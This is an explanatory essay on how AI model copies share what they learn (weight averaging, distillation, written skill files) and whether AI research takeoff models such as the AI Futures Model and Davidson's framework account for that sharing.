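# Shared learning across AI copies and the speed of AI research

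## What it means for AI copies to share what they learn

Shared learning among AI systems is any process that makes what one copy of a model learns available to other copies. This can happen through the numbers inside the model, the data used to train the next model, or written notes. People also share what they learn by teaching and publishing, but they cannot duplicate a trained scientist or average two scientists' brains, while software allows rough equivalents of both. Several researchers build mathematical forecasts of how fast AI research would go once AI systems do most of it, and it is an open question whether those forecasts properly account for this difference.

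### Weights, copies and context

Current AI models are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. Training sets the weights. A program shows the model a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much shorter round of the same process that adds or improves a particular skill.

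The finished weights are a file that a company can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running process is a copy, or instance. Copies that start from the same file begin with the same skills but differ in their context, which is the text a copy has in front of it while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened, and the results of the commands it has run. A context can hold hundreds of pages, and a model can learn a lot from it, such as the conventions of a codebase that wasn't in its training data. But what a model learns in context doesn't enter its weights unless someone arranges for it, so it is otherwise lost when the conversation ends, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stresses.

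Sionic AI's *How We Use Claude Code Skills to Run 1,000+ ML Experiments* (2025) describes how an engineer, working with Anthropic's model Claude, got a failing training run to start. He was training one of Google's Gemma models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers. Some of the chips updated the model while a separate server generated its practice answers. The training program kept trying to send updated weights to the server, which had no means of receiving them, even when the relevant setting was switched to "skip". A small patch fixed the problem. By the end of the session, one copy of Claude had a diagnosis in its context that no other copy had.

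### Four routes by which a skill can spread

The quickest way to spread the diagnosis is to duplicate the copy that made it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new instances can begin with identical weights and identical contexts, without years of education. A new copy is ready as soon as a machine has loaded it. The server diagnosis is stored in the context, so an engineer who duplicates only the weights gets a copy that would have to diagnose the same crash from scratch. Duplicating the context as well solves that, but the old logs then take up the new copy's limited space. Duplication also reproduces faults. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the biases of one model's instances are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken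 longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. If the copy has the wrong theory of the crash, all its duplicates will have it too.

Another route sends changes in the weights from many copies to one model. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, described thousands of identical digital agents that look at thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasted this with hardware whose knowledge depends on its own physical quirks, where a younger machine can only mimic the outputs of an older one, slowly and painfully. In its simplest form the averaging is

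$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $N$ is the number of copies, and $\Delta_i$ is the change that copy $i$'s experience calls for. A thousand copies could each work on a different failing run, and every one of them would then receive the averaged correction. Inside a training cluster this happens continually. For copies out at work, the delay would depend on how often the developer is willing to update and retest a model that people are using.

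Averaging can dilute rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand met the server fault, its correction is averaged in at a thousandth of its strength, and the other corrections may counteract it. The method also relies on the copies having started from the same weights, an assumption that holds less well after long separate learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel distinguished updating one user's weights from merging many diverged versions back into the main model. He granted that merging may be technically harder, though he expects someone to solve it. He also asked how a developer would stop users from planting something malicious in the shared model.

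If one model has trained on debugging runs that crash and another on debugging runs that finish but learn nothing, engineers can try to combine their skills through weight merging, which is arithmetic on the two sets of weights, or distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of others. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "dog" but also assigns probabilities to the other possibilities. A student model trained on those probabilities learns that a dog is more like a wolf than like a turtle. A single student can also learn to reproduce the average of many models, according to the same source. A student of the two debugging models could likewise learn which faults resemble each other. Merging takes little computation, while distillation needs a further training run before anyone can use the combined skills.

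Distillation can lose much of what the teacher model has learned, and what it loses depends on the method. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested a common version in which the student writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each step. The facts to be taught were tables of random digits, which no model can work out by reasoning, and the skill was combining several table lookups in a branching order. Averaged over four small models, students of a teacher with the extra skill solved 79.10% of problems with branching patterns new to them, against 0.72% for students whose teacher had no extra skill or knowledge. Students of a teacher with extra facts recalled only 13.12% of those facts and solved 0.54% of problems that chained several of them.

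Facts transferred poorly because of how training measured the mismatch between student and teacher. The usual measure, reverse KL divergence, weights each discrepancy by the probability that the student gives to an output, so a fact the student would almost never write has little effect. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities instead restored much of the factual transfer. Random tables are an extreme case, but the same pattern appeared on ordinary tests, where mathematics scores rose by 6.47 percentage points and recall of recent facts did not improve. For the failing run, this suggests that the usual training method would transfer the skill of tracing a crash more reliably than the fact that this particular server cannot receive weights.

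Sionic AI took a simpler approach and had Claude write the diagnosis down. At the end of a session, Claude rereads the conversation and drafts a "skill" file with the working settings, the error messages and a table of failed attempts. A colleague reviews the file and adds it to a shared registry, and later sessions consult it when its description matches the task. The method needs no training, and once the reviewer has approved a file, any copy can use it, including copies of a different model. The practice is common. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) reports hundreds of such skills in active use inside the company.

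Models can pass on a surprising amount through written advice. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) had a stronger and a weaker model attempt the same tasks, used another model to compare the records of their attempts, and gave the weaker model a document of the resulting lessons. The lessons closed 75% to 95% of the gap between the two models without any change to the weights. On a spreadsheet test, one weaker model's score rose from 28.0 to 71.7, compared with 79.3 for the stronger model. These figures somewhat overstate what written advice can do. On two of the three benchmarks, the experimenters had given the stronger model a skill document to widen the gap, so part of the gap came from written advice in the first place. On the third, a set of chess puzzles, the stronger model had no such document, and the lessons closed 75% to 88% of the gap.

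A person or model has to choose what goes into the file. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that replaces an outdated function everywhere, breaks something else, undoes the change and writes a small local fix. Most of that record is leftover detail or specific to one project. The reusable part is the habit of keeping the fix local and running every test before trusting it. An engineer could also build the habit into the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, so that every copy would run the tests without reading the file.

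Sharing lessons as text has limits, though. Patel imagines a line of students who have never held a saxophone, each reading the notes left by earlier students. No set of notes would let the next student play well on the first try, and he expects the same of many workplace skills. Notes can also go unread. Before the registry existed, a Sionic AI researcher spent three days on more than fifty configurations of a search model, but his finding ended up in a chat thread that most of the team missed. Notes can spread mistakes too. The Gemma file shows only that training started normally, not that it went well. Because the sending of weights was switched off, the server presumably kept producing practice answers from the old model, and a later copy that follows the file would inherit that problem along with the fix.

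### What a takeoff model is for

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research. It turns guesses about automation into dates and speeds, which matter to anyone estimating how much time there will be to test new systems or write rules for them. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, split research into many tasks, forecast what share AI could perform at each level of computing power, and converted the resulting labour and computing power into better software. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Even with deliberately conservative assumptions, research output in most of its simulations reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

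The number of AI researchers and how much each gets done are central to these models because they create a feedback loop, in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software and so better AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start the loop by replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI ones, doing 900 times as much thinking. They estimate that software progress would initially speed up by only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because experiments still need computing power and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way (the parallelization penalty). Starting from that speed-up, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress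 would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

In a loop like this, a modest error in estimating how much the AI researchers get done can compound. Davidson and Houlden say they extrapolate broad trends rather than model how AIs would improve software, so the structure of their model doesn't show whether the 30,000 AIs learn from one another.

### A one-time jump and a continuing gain

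Copying and merging what AIs learn affect the pace of research differently, but writers on this subject often mention them together. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote of billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings". His earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, discusses the two under separate headings.

Copying removes the need to train each new researcher. A human newcomer needs years of education and then months to learn how the laboratory works, whereas a company can train one AI system at great expense and spread that expense over thousands of copies, which all have the same tacit knowledge. This large advantage comes only once, because after the switch from people to copies there is no further training time to save. Trammell says the transition could also bring a "large one-time jump" in how many researchers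 can work usefully at once, because copies can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. He adds that this number would still be limited.

Pooling lets copies share what they learn after they are created. Suppose each of a thousand copies learns one useful thing a week that the others do not know. Without pooling, each copy knows 52 new things after a year. With perfect pooling, each knows 52,000, or 5,200 if nine in ten lessons turn out to be duplicates. Doubling the number of copies can make each one improve faster, but only if they pool what they learn. If an operator instead replaced the whole population every week with its single best-informed member, each copy would have only 52 lessons at the end of the year, because the other copies' lessons would be lost.

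In Patel's boldest version of the claim, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, pooling the on-the-job experience of all deployed copies might produce an intelligence explosion even without further algorithmic progress. The firms essay is more tentative, as its author is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

### When either would count as an omitted accelerant

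A takeoff model would miss the jump only if it slowed AI researchers with a constraint that copying removes. Training time isn't such a constraint in Davidson and Houlden's model, because its AI systems are fully capable on the day they replace the human staff. Part of the parallelization penalty might be. If modellers base the penalty on human research groups, which have to train newcomers and sometimes miss messages, it may be too large for copies that start from the same weights and read the same logs. Models could also make the opposite error and penalize parallel research too little. Trammell criticizes the standard growth models for putting no ceiling on how much parallel research can speed progress, and without a ceiling in the model, copying can't add speed by raising it.

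The continuing gain depends on more assumptions. Copies would have to learn things on the job that matter for research and that they had not already learned in training. Those lessons would have to help copies working on other problems, which a general method of diagnosis might do but knowledge of one server's quirk mostly would not. Passing the lessons on would also have to take fewer resources than letting other copies rediscover them, even counting the chips that retraining takes away from experiments. Pooling might even slow research if it made all the copies think alike. Patel expects AI systems that learn from different experiences to grow more diverse, and combining those experiences in one model would work against that.

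Even if shared learning brings a real gain, the forecasts may already include it. Davidson and Houlden define "software" to include data, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the code built around a model) as well as algorithms, so a lesson that engineers fine-tune into the next model already counts as software progress. The trends they extrapolate also come from human researchers, who were already sharing code and papers. Shared learning adds to the forecasts only to the extent that copies learn from each other faster or more completely than those researchers did, and that the resulting improvement exceeds what the software term already allows for.

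## The theoretical argument that copies learn faster together

The best-known argument that AI copies could learn from one another much faster than human researchers do comes from Geoffrey Hinton, and it starts with hardware. Digital computers of the same type all run a program in exactly the same way, which requires very precise chips and a lot of energy. Hinton points out that machines built to learn, rather than to follow instructions, could work without being identical. Engineers could use low-power analog circuits that all differ slightly, together with a learning algorithm that exploits the quirks of the particular circuits it runs on. At least one such algorithm exists, and Hinton told an audience in Cambridge, in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, that he would describe it.

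Hinton calls this mortal computation. The learned weights suit only one device, so the knowledge dies with the hardware, as a person's dies with the brain. Digital weights outlast any machine they run on. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, which Hinton says scales much better than any procedure found for analog hardware. Backpropagation would help even a single copy working alone, so the advantage that matters for shared learning is the averaging of weight changes across copies. Hinton thinks this averaging is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

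Hinton estimated how much faster AI copies share information than people do in an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell for *Machine Learning*, a podcast series about the history of the field. If copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange the weight changes they compute from their data, each round of sharing carries roughly a trillion bits. A spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, and people manage ten bits a second at best. Hinton concluded that AI systems are billions of times better than people at sharing information. At ten bits a second, a person would have to talk for about 3,200 years to convey a trillion bits. He told Mitchell that this comparison convinced him in early 2023 that AI was a better form of intelligence than ours, and an existential threat that he had not fully appreciated.

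Sharing matters more for some kinds of learning than for others. Chips can process stored images far faster than a person could look at them, so a single network could in principle learn from a large dataset alone, and extra copies mainly shorten the wait. An agent that acts in the world can't speed up its experience this way, because other people and agents take time to reply. Hinton expects sharing to be an even bigger advantage for such agents. AI research is partly limited in the same way, since a week-long training run won't finish sooner because the AI supervising it thinks faster. But a thousand copies supervising a thousand runs would get a thousand weeks of results in that week, if the company had enough chips for all the runs.

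### How many copies could learn at once

The amount of computation used to train a model gives a rough idea of how many copies its developer can run. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a given number of tokens takes about as much computation as running the finished model on three times as many, because each training step runs forward through the network to compute the model's output and then backward, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens, so the same computation could have run it on about 900 billion. If people think at 380 words a minute, or about 505 tokens, 900 billion tokens is roughly 3,400 years of nonstop thinking.

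A forecast made in 2023 extended this reasoning to the language models of 2030. Training datasets were growing, and the forecast put the equivalent figure for a 2030 model at 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Suppose that the training run lasts 1.2 years. The developer's chips can then do 1.8 million years of thinking in 1.2 years, which means they can run

$$N = \frac{1.8\ \text{million}}{1.2} = 1.5\ \text{million}$$

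copies at human speed. Rounding down to a million, the copies would gather a million days of experience every day. That is about 2,740 years, which the forecast rounded to 2,500. Carrying the full range through the same steps gives anything from about 900 to 23,000 years of experience a day.

A separate estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. If each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, the model was producing about 50,000 person-days of text a day. Twenty times as many users would bring that to a million person-days, which seemed plausible by 2030.

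Both estimates count words processed, and the forecast called the result "human-equivalent years of learning", which assumes that a copy learns as much from each word as a person does. The forecast's own numbers suggest that it learns less. If training takes as much computation as 1.8 million years of thinking, the training data amount to a third of that, or 600,000 years of reading. A day of pooled experience would add 2,500 years, so the copies would have to work for eight months to gather as much text as the original training run. Experience on the job may well be worth more per word than text from the web, since it includes the results of the copy's own actions, but 2,500 years a day is still less startling when the model needed 600,000 years of reading before anyone used it.

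Learning from all this experience would also leave fewer chips for gathering it. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as running the model on it, so a company that trained on everything its copies read would use three-quarters of its computation for training. With the same chips, it could run 250,000 copies instead of a million, unless it trained on only a small selection of what they read.

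### Merging inside an automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a tentative essay Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the idea to a whole organisation. It imagines Google under an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai sees filtered reports and dashboards, while a central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out smaller, specialised copies of itself and taking back what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel cites Tesla's self-driving software as a precedent, since it learns from the driving records of millions of drivers.

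He doesn't think the central model would have to average weight changes. It could read summaries, exchange internal representations (the lists of numbers in which a network encodes what it is processing), or have specific weights edited to add a particular insight. Averaging dilutes rare lessons, and any of these methods could avoid that. But they are different technologies, so the success of averaging inside training clusters is not evidence that they would work.

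Patel's essay draws its broader support from the study of cultural evolution. It quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that some societies are more innovative than others largely because information spreads more freely among their people and across generations. Patel adds that historical data point to population size as the key input to innovation. An AI firm would have millions of workers and, in his words, "perfect knowledge transfer". But a million copies of one model may not count as a million minds in Henrich's sense, because their biases are so correlated. Patel also qualifies the claim of perfect transfer in a footnote. He suggests that AI systems might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, where some loss would be useful because having to compress a thought turns it into usable insight.

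The essay also describes copying whole teams, and even whole firms, that have worked well. Patel borrows this point from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that successful corporations don't take over every market because they consist of people and can't reproduce. Firms made of software could be copied, which would let good ways of working spread quickly. This is closer to natural selection than to pooling, because the copied firm doesn't inherit what its failed competitors learned.

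Patel's boldest claim is that pooling what copies learn could by itself cause an intelligence explosion. In November 2025 he put this to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had said that he thinks of a superintelligence as something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel replied that if copies of such a learner learned every job in the economy at once and pooled their knowledge, the model would be "functionally" superintelligent, even if it never improved its own learning algorithm.

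Sutskever agreed that rapid economic growth was likely, but he didn't commit to predicting an explosion. He said it is hard to know how rapid the growth would be because the world is very big and different parts of it move at different speeds. The same caution applies to AI research wherever progress depends on long training runs, since pooling what copies have learned doesn't make the next run finish sooner.

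Patel also argued that such a system must be physically possible, since humans show that efficient learning is possible and digital computers already exist, so someone only has to combine the two. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible in the long run, but a weaker guide to how soon it might happen, and Hinton's account of mortal computation gives a reason for doubt. If brains learn efficiently partly because each one exploits the quirks of its own hardware, the same feature that makes them efficient also stops them from merging. Hinton himself, however, thinks digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

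### Bits sent and bits learned

Hinton's trillion bits measure the size of the weight update, which can contain far less information about the world. Weight changes computed from some experience can't contain more information about the world than the experience did. A copy running at human speed processes about 730,000 tokens a day. Suppose each token provides, on average, one bit that the copy could not have predicted, which is probably an overestimate for a copy that wrote much of the text itself. A day's experience then contains 730,000 bits of new information, and the trillion-bit update is more than a million times larger. At Hinton's ten bits a second, a person could communicate those 730,000 bits in about 20 hours.

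Reinforcement learning widens the gap further. In its simplest form, as Sutskever explained to Patel, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it gets a grade, and training then applies that one score to every action along the way. Sutskever said that each long attempt therefore yields a relatively small amount of learning. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and less than that when the result is predictable. If a model passes 1% of its attempts, the average grade carries

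$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08\ \text{bits.}$$

The copy would still have to send up to a trillion numbers to share the resulting update, though one written sentence about why the attempt failed could be more useful. Sutskever expects developers to get more out of each attempt by using value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. If an approach looks hopeless after a thousand steps, the model could learn from that immediately.

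Sharing weights looks much better when many copies contribute. A million copies with 730,000 bits of new information each would have 730 billion bits between them, which is close to Hinton's trillion. A person listening at ten bits a second would need 2,300 years to hear it all, whereas a combined weight update stays the same size however many copies contribute. The update can also carry skills that no copy could put into words.

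Hinton compares weight sharing between AI systems to conversation between people, which is the wrong baseline for a forecast of AI research. AI systems can also share text, and a model can read a long document in seconds. The advantage of sharing weights over sharing text is therefore much smaller than a factor of billions, and there may be no advantage for a lesson that fits in a paragraph.

### From experience to learning

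A simple product shows what has to be true for a million copies to learn as much as the 2023 forecast implied:

$$L = N \times e \times u \times s$$

Here $L$ is the pooled learning per day, measured in days of human learning, and $N$ is the number of copies. The efficiency $e$ is how much a copy learns from a day's experience compared with a person, $u$ is the share of lessons left after removing duplicates, and $s$ is the share of those that survives being passed on. Equating a million days of experience with 2,500 years of human learning assumes that $e$, $u$ and $s$ are all 1. $N$ can be calculated from the number of chips, but the other three are empirical, and the nature of digital hardware doesn't settle them. If a copy learned a hundredth as much as a person, nine lessons in ten were duplicates, and half of the rest were lost in transfer, a million copies would do 500 days of human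 learning a day. That is still a lot to learn in a day, but it is about 16 months instead of 2,500 years.

The efficiency could be much lower than a hundredth. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he cited teenagers who can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. The long evolution of human vision might explain that example, but he added that people are also better learners in mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If a copy learned a millionth as much as a person from the same experience, a million copies together would learn as much as one person.

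Efficiency also depends on whether a copy learns in context or in its weights. A copy can learn a lot from reading something once in context, but training the same lessons into the weights usually takes many more examples. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents lacked continual learning and that you couldn't tell them something and expect them to remember it. Agents have become far more capable since then, and they can work around part of the problem by reading lessons saved in files.

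Low efficiency weakens the claim that pooling would make AI systems learn much faster than people, but copies that pool might still learn much faster than copies that don't. The second comparison is the one that matters when judging whether a forecast has left something out. A model that needs a thousand times as much experience as a person also has more to gain from pooling, because it could never gather that much experience alone.

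Duplicates set a limit of their own. Suppose that there are $M$ lessons for copies to learn from the work they are currently doing, and that each of $N$ copies learns one of them at random. The expected number of different lessons is about

$$M\left(1 - e^{-N/M}\right)$$

where this $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718. With a million copies and a million possible lessons, the group learns about 632,000 different ones. With only 100,000 possible lessons, a million copies learn nearly all of them, and adding nine million more copies achieves almost nothing. Repeated lessons do have some value, since they help to separate real patterns from chance. But random error falls only with the square root of the number of observations, so a million copies measuring the same thing reduce it by a factor of a thousand. Engineers run into a related limit in ordinary training, the critical batch size,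 beyond which more data per update speeds learning very little.

New lessons often depend on earlier ones, which is another reason not to read "2,500 years a day" too literally. Someone who lived for 2,500 years would have more than 900,000 days, each building on the one before. A million copies that pooled their lessons every night would build on each other's work once a day, or 365 times a year. They would learn a great deal each day, but a question that takes a hundred successive experiments to answer would still take a hundred days. More frequent pooling would shorten that only if the experiments also finished sooner.

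### Whether specialised copies can still share

How much of what one copy learns can be passed to the others depends partly on how far the copies have diverged. The optimistic argument is that fine-tuning is just a series of weight updates computed from data, and developers already combine such updates from thousands of chips when they train a large model. The chips don't have to be perfectly synchronized. In large reinforcement learning systems, many copies collect experience using slightly outdated weights while other machines compute the next update, and engineers still describe this as training a single model. On this view, combining fine-tunes is a solved problem, and the only open question is how much efficiency is lost when updates arrive late.

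The analogy with a training cluster works for copies that do a few hours of varied work and report back, but it is weaker for copies that spend months on different jobs. The chips in a cluster usually draw on the same mixture of data and return to nearly the same weights after every step, while specialists learn from different data and their weights diverge. A network trained only on genomes will probably predict DNA better than one of the same size that is also trained on computer code. A network has limited capacity, and training devotes it to whatever reduces the average error most, so a network trained on both may learn many minor patterns in code and miss a rare but important one in DNA. A company that wants the best performance on each job may therefore end up with models whose weights have little in common, and an update computed for one would be of no use to another.

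The usual reply is that specialists can still share within their own kind, so every copy of a genome model can receive what any other copy of it has learned. This is true, but each copy then has fewer others to learn from. A firm with a million copies divided equally among a thousand specialisms has a thousand groups of a thousand, and breakthroughs that combine two fields would need some other way of sharing knowledge. The need for specialists is itself disputed, because large general models have often beaten smaller ones designed for a single task. In his essay, Patel expects AI firms to specialise heavily in skills, which take up a lot of a network's capacity, and to keep most facts in common, since facts take up little. That would make merging easiest for facts and hardest for skills, which is a difficulty for the argument that merging will spread tacit expertise.

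Copies could avoid the problem by sharing examples instead of weight changes. In one version, each copy does its ordinary work and occasionally sends a central cluster some text about a new or difficult case, which takes up a few kilobytes rather than trillions of bits. The cluster trains on these cases and sends small updates back to all the copies, so that none is more than a few hours out of date. Specialists could learn from each other's cases even with different weights, and training only on hard cases would avoid most of the compute needed to train on everything. The text is much like what human researchers publish, but copies gain more from it because one round of training teaches every copy of a model, whereas each human reader has to study the paper. The design depends on copies recognising which experiences are worth sending, and a copy that has misunderstood a failure may not realise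 that it has anything to report.

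## How takeoff models count AI researchers

The AI Futures Model is useful for studying shared learning because it separates the labour of writing code from the judgement needed to choose experiments, and AI copies could share what they learn about both. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains it in words. The account below follows the equations in a comment on that post, written by a reader who had spent about an hour with two of the model's authors.

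### From coding labour to experiments

In the model, a company's coders do many different tasks, and AI becomes able to do more and more of them. The labour on task $i$ is

$$G_i = H_i + \eta_i A_i$$

where $H_i$ is human labour, $A_i$ is the computing power that runs AI coders on the task, and $\eta_i$ is how much labour each unit of that computing power supplies. It is zero until AI can do the task, and it grows as models improve. Total coding labour $L$ combines all the tasks:

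$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{-2}\,di\right)^{-1/2}$$

The exponent of −2 makes the tasks poor substitutes for one another, so a company with unlimited help writing tests but nobody to debug would get little done.

Then comes the parallelization penalty:

$$\tilde{L} = L^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.5$$

A hundred times as much coding labour therefore counts as the original workforce working ten times as fast. The takeoff model adds human and AI labour together before it applies this penalty for working in parallel, so it penalises a million copies of one AI exactly as much as human coders supplying the same amount of labour.

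Coders also need chips to run experiments on. The number of experiments a company gets through, $X$, depends on both:

$$X = \left(\alpha\,\tilde{C}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{L}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \tilde{C} = C^{0.65}, \quad \rho \approx -0.155$$

Here $C$ is experiment compute, which has diminishing returns of its own, and $\alpha$ sets how much it matters relative to labour. Because $\rho$ is negative, a fixed number of chips limits what extra labour can achieve. The modellers are very unsure where that limit is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

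Suppose the ceiling is 20, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The penalty cuts a hundredfold increase in coding labour to a tenfold one, which would then raise the number of experiments only about 2.1 times. Improvements in coding therefore matter less and less in the model once AI does most of the coding.

### Research taste

Research taste has a much more direct effect, because it multiplies everything else. Research effort is

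$$R = T \times X$$

where $T$ is the average taste of the company's researchers. A median human researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, meaning that each experiment this person chooses is worth 3.7 times as much. That works out at a factor of about 1.5 for each standard deviation of skill. The model extends the same scale to AI, whose taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. Effective compute, $E$, is the amount of computation a developer would need to train an equally good model with today's methods.

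The rest of the loop is short. Research effort improves software efficiency $S$, and better software raises effective compute:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R, \qquad E = C_{\text{train}} \times S$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. Each time $S$ doubles, research effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{\beta}$ to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. If taste grows faster than that, it can keep speeding up progress without any more chips or coders until it nears physical limits. This happened in 38% of simulations that used the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the authors. In his median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving.

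Taste depends only on effective compute. Two companies with equally capable models have equally good AI taste, even if one company's copies have run ten thousand experiments and the other's have run ten. Experiments improve taste only indirectly, by leading to better software and so to a better model. A copy doesn't get better at choosing experiments by seeing the results of earlier ones, whether its own or other copies'.

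Another commenter on the post objected to this, arguing that taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and that researchers acquire it by running experiments or learning about other people's. On this view, taste grows with experience and loses value as research moves into unfamiliar territory. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert might build it up once, but would not keep replenishing it. The commenter's version would give shared learning an obvious place in the model, since taste would depend on how many experiments a team runs and how much it learns from each. A thousand copies that pooled their results would develop taste faster than a thousand that didn't.

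The commenter's picture seems closer to how people become good researchers. It may be less true of AI systems, which get much of their skill from training before they run any experiments of their own. How quickly research taste goes out of date also matters a lot, but nobody seems to have measured it. If general good judgement carries over to new problems, copies could get most of that judgement from training, and pooling new results would add little.

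The model also averages taste instead of adding it up. Once AI systems are better than all the human researchers, $T$ is the taste of the current AI model, however many copies the company runs. The reader who wrote out the equations questioned the averaging for humans, because the few best researchers set the direction for everyone else and so have more influence than an average gives them. An author replied that the team had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. The same problem would arise with AI if copies learned different things on the job, because an average would dilute one copy's discovery even though that copy could write it down for the rest.

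### What changed in 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since revised other parts of the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added new ways to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue. They also dropped the assumption that software improvements take effect immediately. A company now has to train a new AI model first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

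That change makes sense for a new training method, which has no effect until someone trains a model with it, but less sense for what copies learn on the job. A copy that reads another's notes can choose better experiments the same afternoon, and small weight updates could go out between large training runs. The revision therefore makes the takeoff model's omission of shared learning slightly more important, because shared learning could partly avoid the delay it adds.

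The AI Futures Project also raised some of its estimates for taste, after early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI taste was improving faster than expected. Lifland raised his median estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7 to 4, and his parameter for how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his estimate of that parameter at 3. If the evaluation captured some of what copies learn from each other, a higher estimate would include it without a separate model. A test of single copies, each working from the same starting point, would not measure this learning.

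METR's simplified version of the model has even fewer ways to represent shared learning. It multiplies labour by computing power, each raised to a power, and leaves out superhuman research taste. Anything that copies learned from each other would have to be represented as extra labour or a smaller penalty on labour.

### Davidson's framework and the Forethought reports

In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson set out in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, AI adds to the research workforce as it takes over more tasks. Davidson used standard equations from the economics of growth to model how this labour improves software and hardware. The equations relate technological progress to research spending and allow for ideas getting harder to find. They describe research by people, so a forecaster who applies them to AI also assumes that AI researchers crowd each other as people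 do.

For research on computer chips in the GATE model, Epoch AI defines $\lambda$ as the extent to which research efforts "crowd each other out" and divides it by a parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio, usually written $r$, determines how much progress a given increase in research produces.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, relies on the same ratio. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Software probably improved faster. If that continued after AI took over the research, each doubling of software efficiency would supply more than enough extra AI labour to produce the next doubling.

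This method never has to estimate the parallelization penalty by itself. In the software equation above, suppose research effort is just $L^{\lambda}$, the number of researchers with the penalty applied. If software improves at a steady percentage rate $g_S$ while the number of researchers grows at $g_L$, then

$$r = \frac{g_S}{g_L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If software efficiency grows 1.5 times as fast as the number of researchers ($r = 1.5$), the penalty for working in parallel could be mild while ideas get harder to find fairly quickly ($\lambda = 0.75$, $\beta = 0.5$), or the penalty could be severe while ideas get harder to find slowly ($\lambda = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.2$). Forecasters can use $r$ to judge whether the current trend will feed on itself without knowing which is right, as long as AI researchers face the same penalty as people. If they don't, the historical ratio doesn't apply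 to them. For example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 with $\beta$ unchanged would raise $r$ by a fifth.

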